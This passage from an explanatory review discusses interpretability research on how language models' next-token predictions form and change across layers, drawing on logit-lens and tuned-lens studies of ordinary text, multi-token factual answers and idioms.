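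Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between the stages are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. A memorised phrase could therefore be an exception, with its ending already the model's top prediction before the supposed prediction stage begins.

### How often the top token changes

For ordinary text, the top guess in an early layer usually differs from the model's final prediction. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens on Wikipedia passages and found that later layers replaced about 60–80% of the top guesses in early layers. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, later layers replaced almost 80% of the first layer's guesses that were among the ten most frequent tokens, and nearly all of those outside the hundred most frequent.

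These rates don't show how late the changes happen, since a guess that disappears at layer 3 counts as much as one that disappears at layer 30. The type of word gives a better indication. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that word first became the top guess at about layer 5, on average, in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, the average was close to layer 20 of 32, so at most the last third of the network could be left for sharpening those predictions.

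Later layers may do more than sharpen an early prediction, even when it matches the final output. If the model predicts "the" at layer 5 in most contexts, later layers still have to determine when to keep it.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found changes even later. They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, then divided each model into three phases by how much the directions the lens relies on changed from one layer to the next.

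| Phase | Average share of depth | Positions where the final token leads |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | rises from about 20% to 35% |
| Middle | 59% | rises to about 56% |
| Last | 21% | rises further |

If these readings are right, the top token still has to change at about 44% of positions in the last fifth of the network. The true figure may be lower, because a lens can miss a prediction that is already present in another form. In the middle phase, the logit lens showed the final token in first place at only about 3–10% of positions, far fewer than the tuned lens did, and a better lens might find it at more positions still.

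In deeper models, the middle phase took up more layers, while the other two grew little or not at all. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that deeper models use their extra layers mainly to choose between candidates. They didn't intervene in the models, so their account of what each phase does is an interpretation of correlations.

In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) also reports that predictions settle late in most of six models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence because Hu used the logit lens, which can make a prediction seem to appear later than it does.

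Counting changes also doesn't show whether they improve the prediction, so *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) counts changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong. In the later layers, corrections increased more than new mistakes and came to outnumber them. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, so the result may not apply to GPT-2 or Llama. The same count for idioms would show whether late layers ever correct an ending that early layers got wrong.

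### Changes below first place

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model only sharpens its prediction after the top token stops changing. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2 XL at 60,000 positions in news articles. For each of the top five places in the final ranking, they found the layer after which the token in that place no longer changed.

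The top predictions tended to settle in order of rank. In one example, "toy" stayed first from layer 44 of 48, "ball" stayed second from layer 45 and "ribbon" stayed third from layer 46. The lower-ranked words were still changing places after the top word had settled, which sharpening alone can't explain.

This reordering may not require any useful computation. An untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights also settled its top four tokens in order. The logits at the top of a ranking are usually further apart than those lower down, so a small random change can swap the fourth and fifth tokens more easily than the first and second, which could produce the same pattern.

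Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model instead works through a series of tasks, first choosing the top-ranked token, then the second-ranked one, and so on. In support, a simple classifier could tell from a layer's vector which rank the model was choosing a token for, with 91.4% accuracy (20% by chance). But the classifier also reached 86.1% on the untrained model (33.3% by chance), so much of what it detects doesn't depend on training.

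The study included only positions where the top token had settled by 85% of the model's depth, so it shows what happens after the top token settles early but not how often it does.

### What the second half of the network contributes

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) makes the strongest case that late layers do little more than adjust the prediction. Most of its experiments use ten school maths problems and Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than those in the idiom studies.

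The researchers skipped one layer at a time for every token up to a chosen position, then measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network hardly affected later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet these layers were about as important as earlier ones for predicting the next token at the current position. The researchers conclude that the second half refines the current prediction without producing results that later tokens can reuse.

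This supports the idea that models recognise phrases early. If a model identifies Diana at "Wales", later tokens can use that information only if attention can retrieve it from "Wales". In these experiments, nearly everything that later tokens needed was available by the middle of the network. However, the experiments used maths problems, which contain few names and idioms, and the middle of a very deep model is still many layers in.

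The experiments don't show that the second half of the network only sharpens the prediction. From about the middle of the network, the logit lens readings shared more and more of their top five tokens with the final output. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant can't bring new tokens into the top five, so Csordás and colleagues use "refining" to mean more than sharpening. Part of the increase in shared tokens may come from the logit lens working better in later layers.

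They also measured whether each layer's output pointed in the same direction as the residual stream. In much of the first half of the network, it tended to point the opposite way, as if the layers were erasing information. From the middle onwards it pointed the same way, which suggests that these layers strengthen what the residual stream already contains. But because of the rescaling step, strengthening everything equally would leave the logits unchanged. The layers must therefore strengthen some parts more than others, which could change the ranking of tokens as well as the model's confidence.

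Each late layer affected the prediction but depended little on the others. This fits the prediction ensembling that Lad and colleagues describe, in which each layer contributes its own evidence for or against particular tokens.

Harder maths problems, and questions that required more steps, didn't make the model rely on deeper layers. This result and the finding that nouns become the top prediction later than determiners can both be true, because the measurements differ. Gupta and colleagues recorded when the final token first became the top prediction, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured which layers affect later computation. A model could use every layer for every token, even if some tokens become the top prediction at earlier layers than others.

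### Answers of several tokens

In some answers, the first word depends on a fact and the later words complete a fixed phrase. For example, the correct continuation of "The Statue of Liberty is located in" is "New York City". The model has to recall where the statue is to produce "New", but after "New York" it can produce "City" by completing a familiar name.

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to compare the tokens of such answers. The table shows the average layer at which the correct token first became the top prediction in Pythia 6.9B.

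| Token | Approximate layer (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | 27 |
| Second token of a three-token answer | 20 |
| Third token of a three-token answer | 12 |

In Llama 3 8B, one-token answers became the top prediction at about layer 20, and the first tokens of longer answers did so at about layer 25. The researchers suggest that starting a longer answer is harder because the model also has to predict the tokens that follow.

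The averages cover different prompts, because the study kept only those for which the model generated the right answer. For Pythia 6.9B, it kept 409 prompts for the first of three tokens, 846 for the second and 924 for the third. Some facts that were too hard for the model at the first token may have entered the average only at the third. Following the same answers across all three tokens would show how much of the difference comes from this selection.

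When the model recalled a wrong fact, the third token still became the top prediction at an earlier layer than the first. But the first token of a longer answer no longer needed more layers to get there than a one-token answer did, so having several tokens to produce doesn't always delay the first one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer may take less effort to recall.

The fall from layer 27 to layer 12 suggests that completing a phrase takes fewer layers than recalling the fact that introduces it. It doesn't show that the model has stored "New York City" as a unit, since "York" alone may make "City" likely. A prompt ending in "York" without "New" before it would help distinguish the two explanations.

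### Ordinary text, facts and fixed phrases

For ordinary text, the layers after the first few do more than sharpen the prediction. They replace most early predictions, and content words often become the top prediction only after more than half of the layers. At many positions, the last few layers may only sharpen the prediction, but they also suppress particular tokens and sometimes reduce confidence.

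The claim that later layers only sharpen the prediction fits factual recall even less well. In Pythia 6.9B, the first token of the answer became the top prediction between layers 15 and 27 on average, so the earlier layers had produced no correct prediction to sharpen. In some models, the last layers then lower the probability of the correct answer.

The claim that later layers only sharpen the prediction is most plausible for fixed phrases. The words that determine the ending of "play it by" are close together, so predicting it doesn't require information from distant text. It also doesn't require a relation such as the one between a country and its capital. If the phrase has only one familiar ending, there is no strong alternative for later layers to rule out. The idiom ablations are consistent with this account.

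Some of this advantage comes from how Haviv and colleagues chose their idioms. They left out short ones, such as "break a leg", for which later layers might have to select one of several endings. Interpreting an idiom can also require later layers when the earlier context conflicts with its figurative meaning.

Even for the idioms the researchers kept, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that GPT-2's upper layers seldom replace a memorised ending. It doesn't show whether those layers sharpen the prediction in the strict sense, because the rank and probability curves would look much the same if the layers added evidence for "ear" or suppressed "the book".

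One could test whether later layers only sharpen the prediction by taking idioms whose ending already ranks first at layer 12 of GPT-2 medium and plotting the final logits of the top 20 candidates against their logits at layer 12. Points close to a straight line with a slope above 1 would indicate sharpening. If only the idiom's ending rose above the line, the later layers would be adding support for that word. The logit lens would suit this test better than the tuned lens, whose trained matrix may already scale a middle layer's logits to match the final output.
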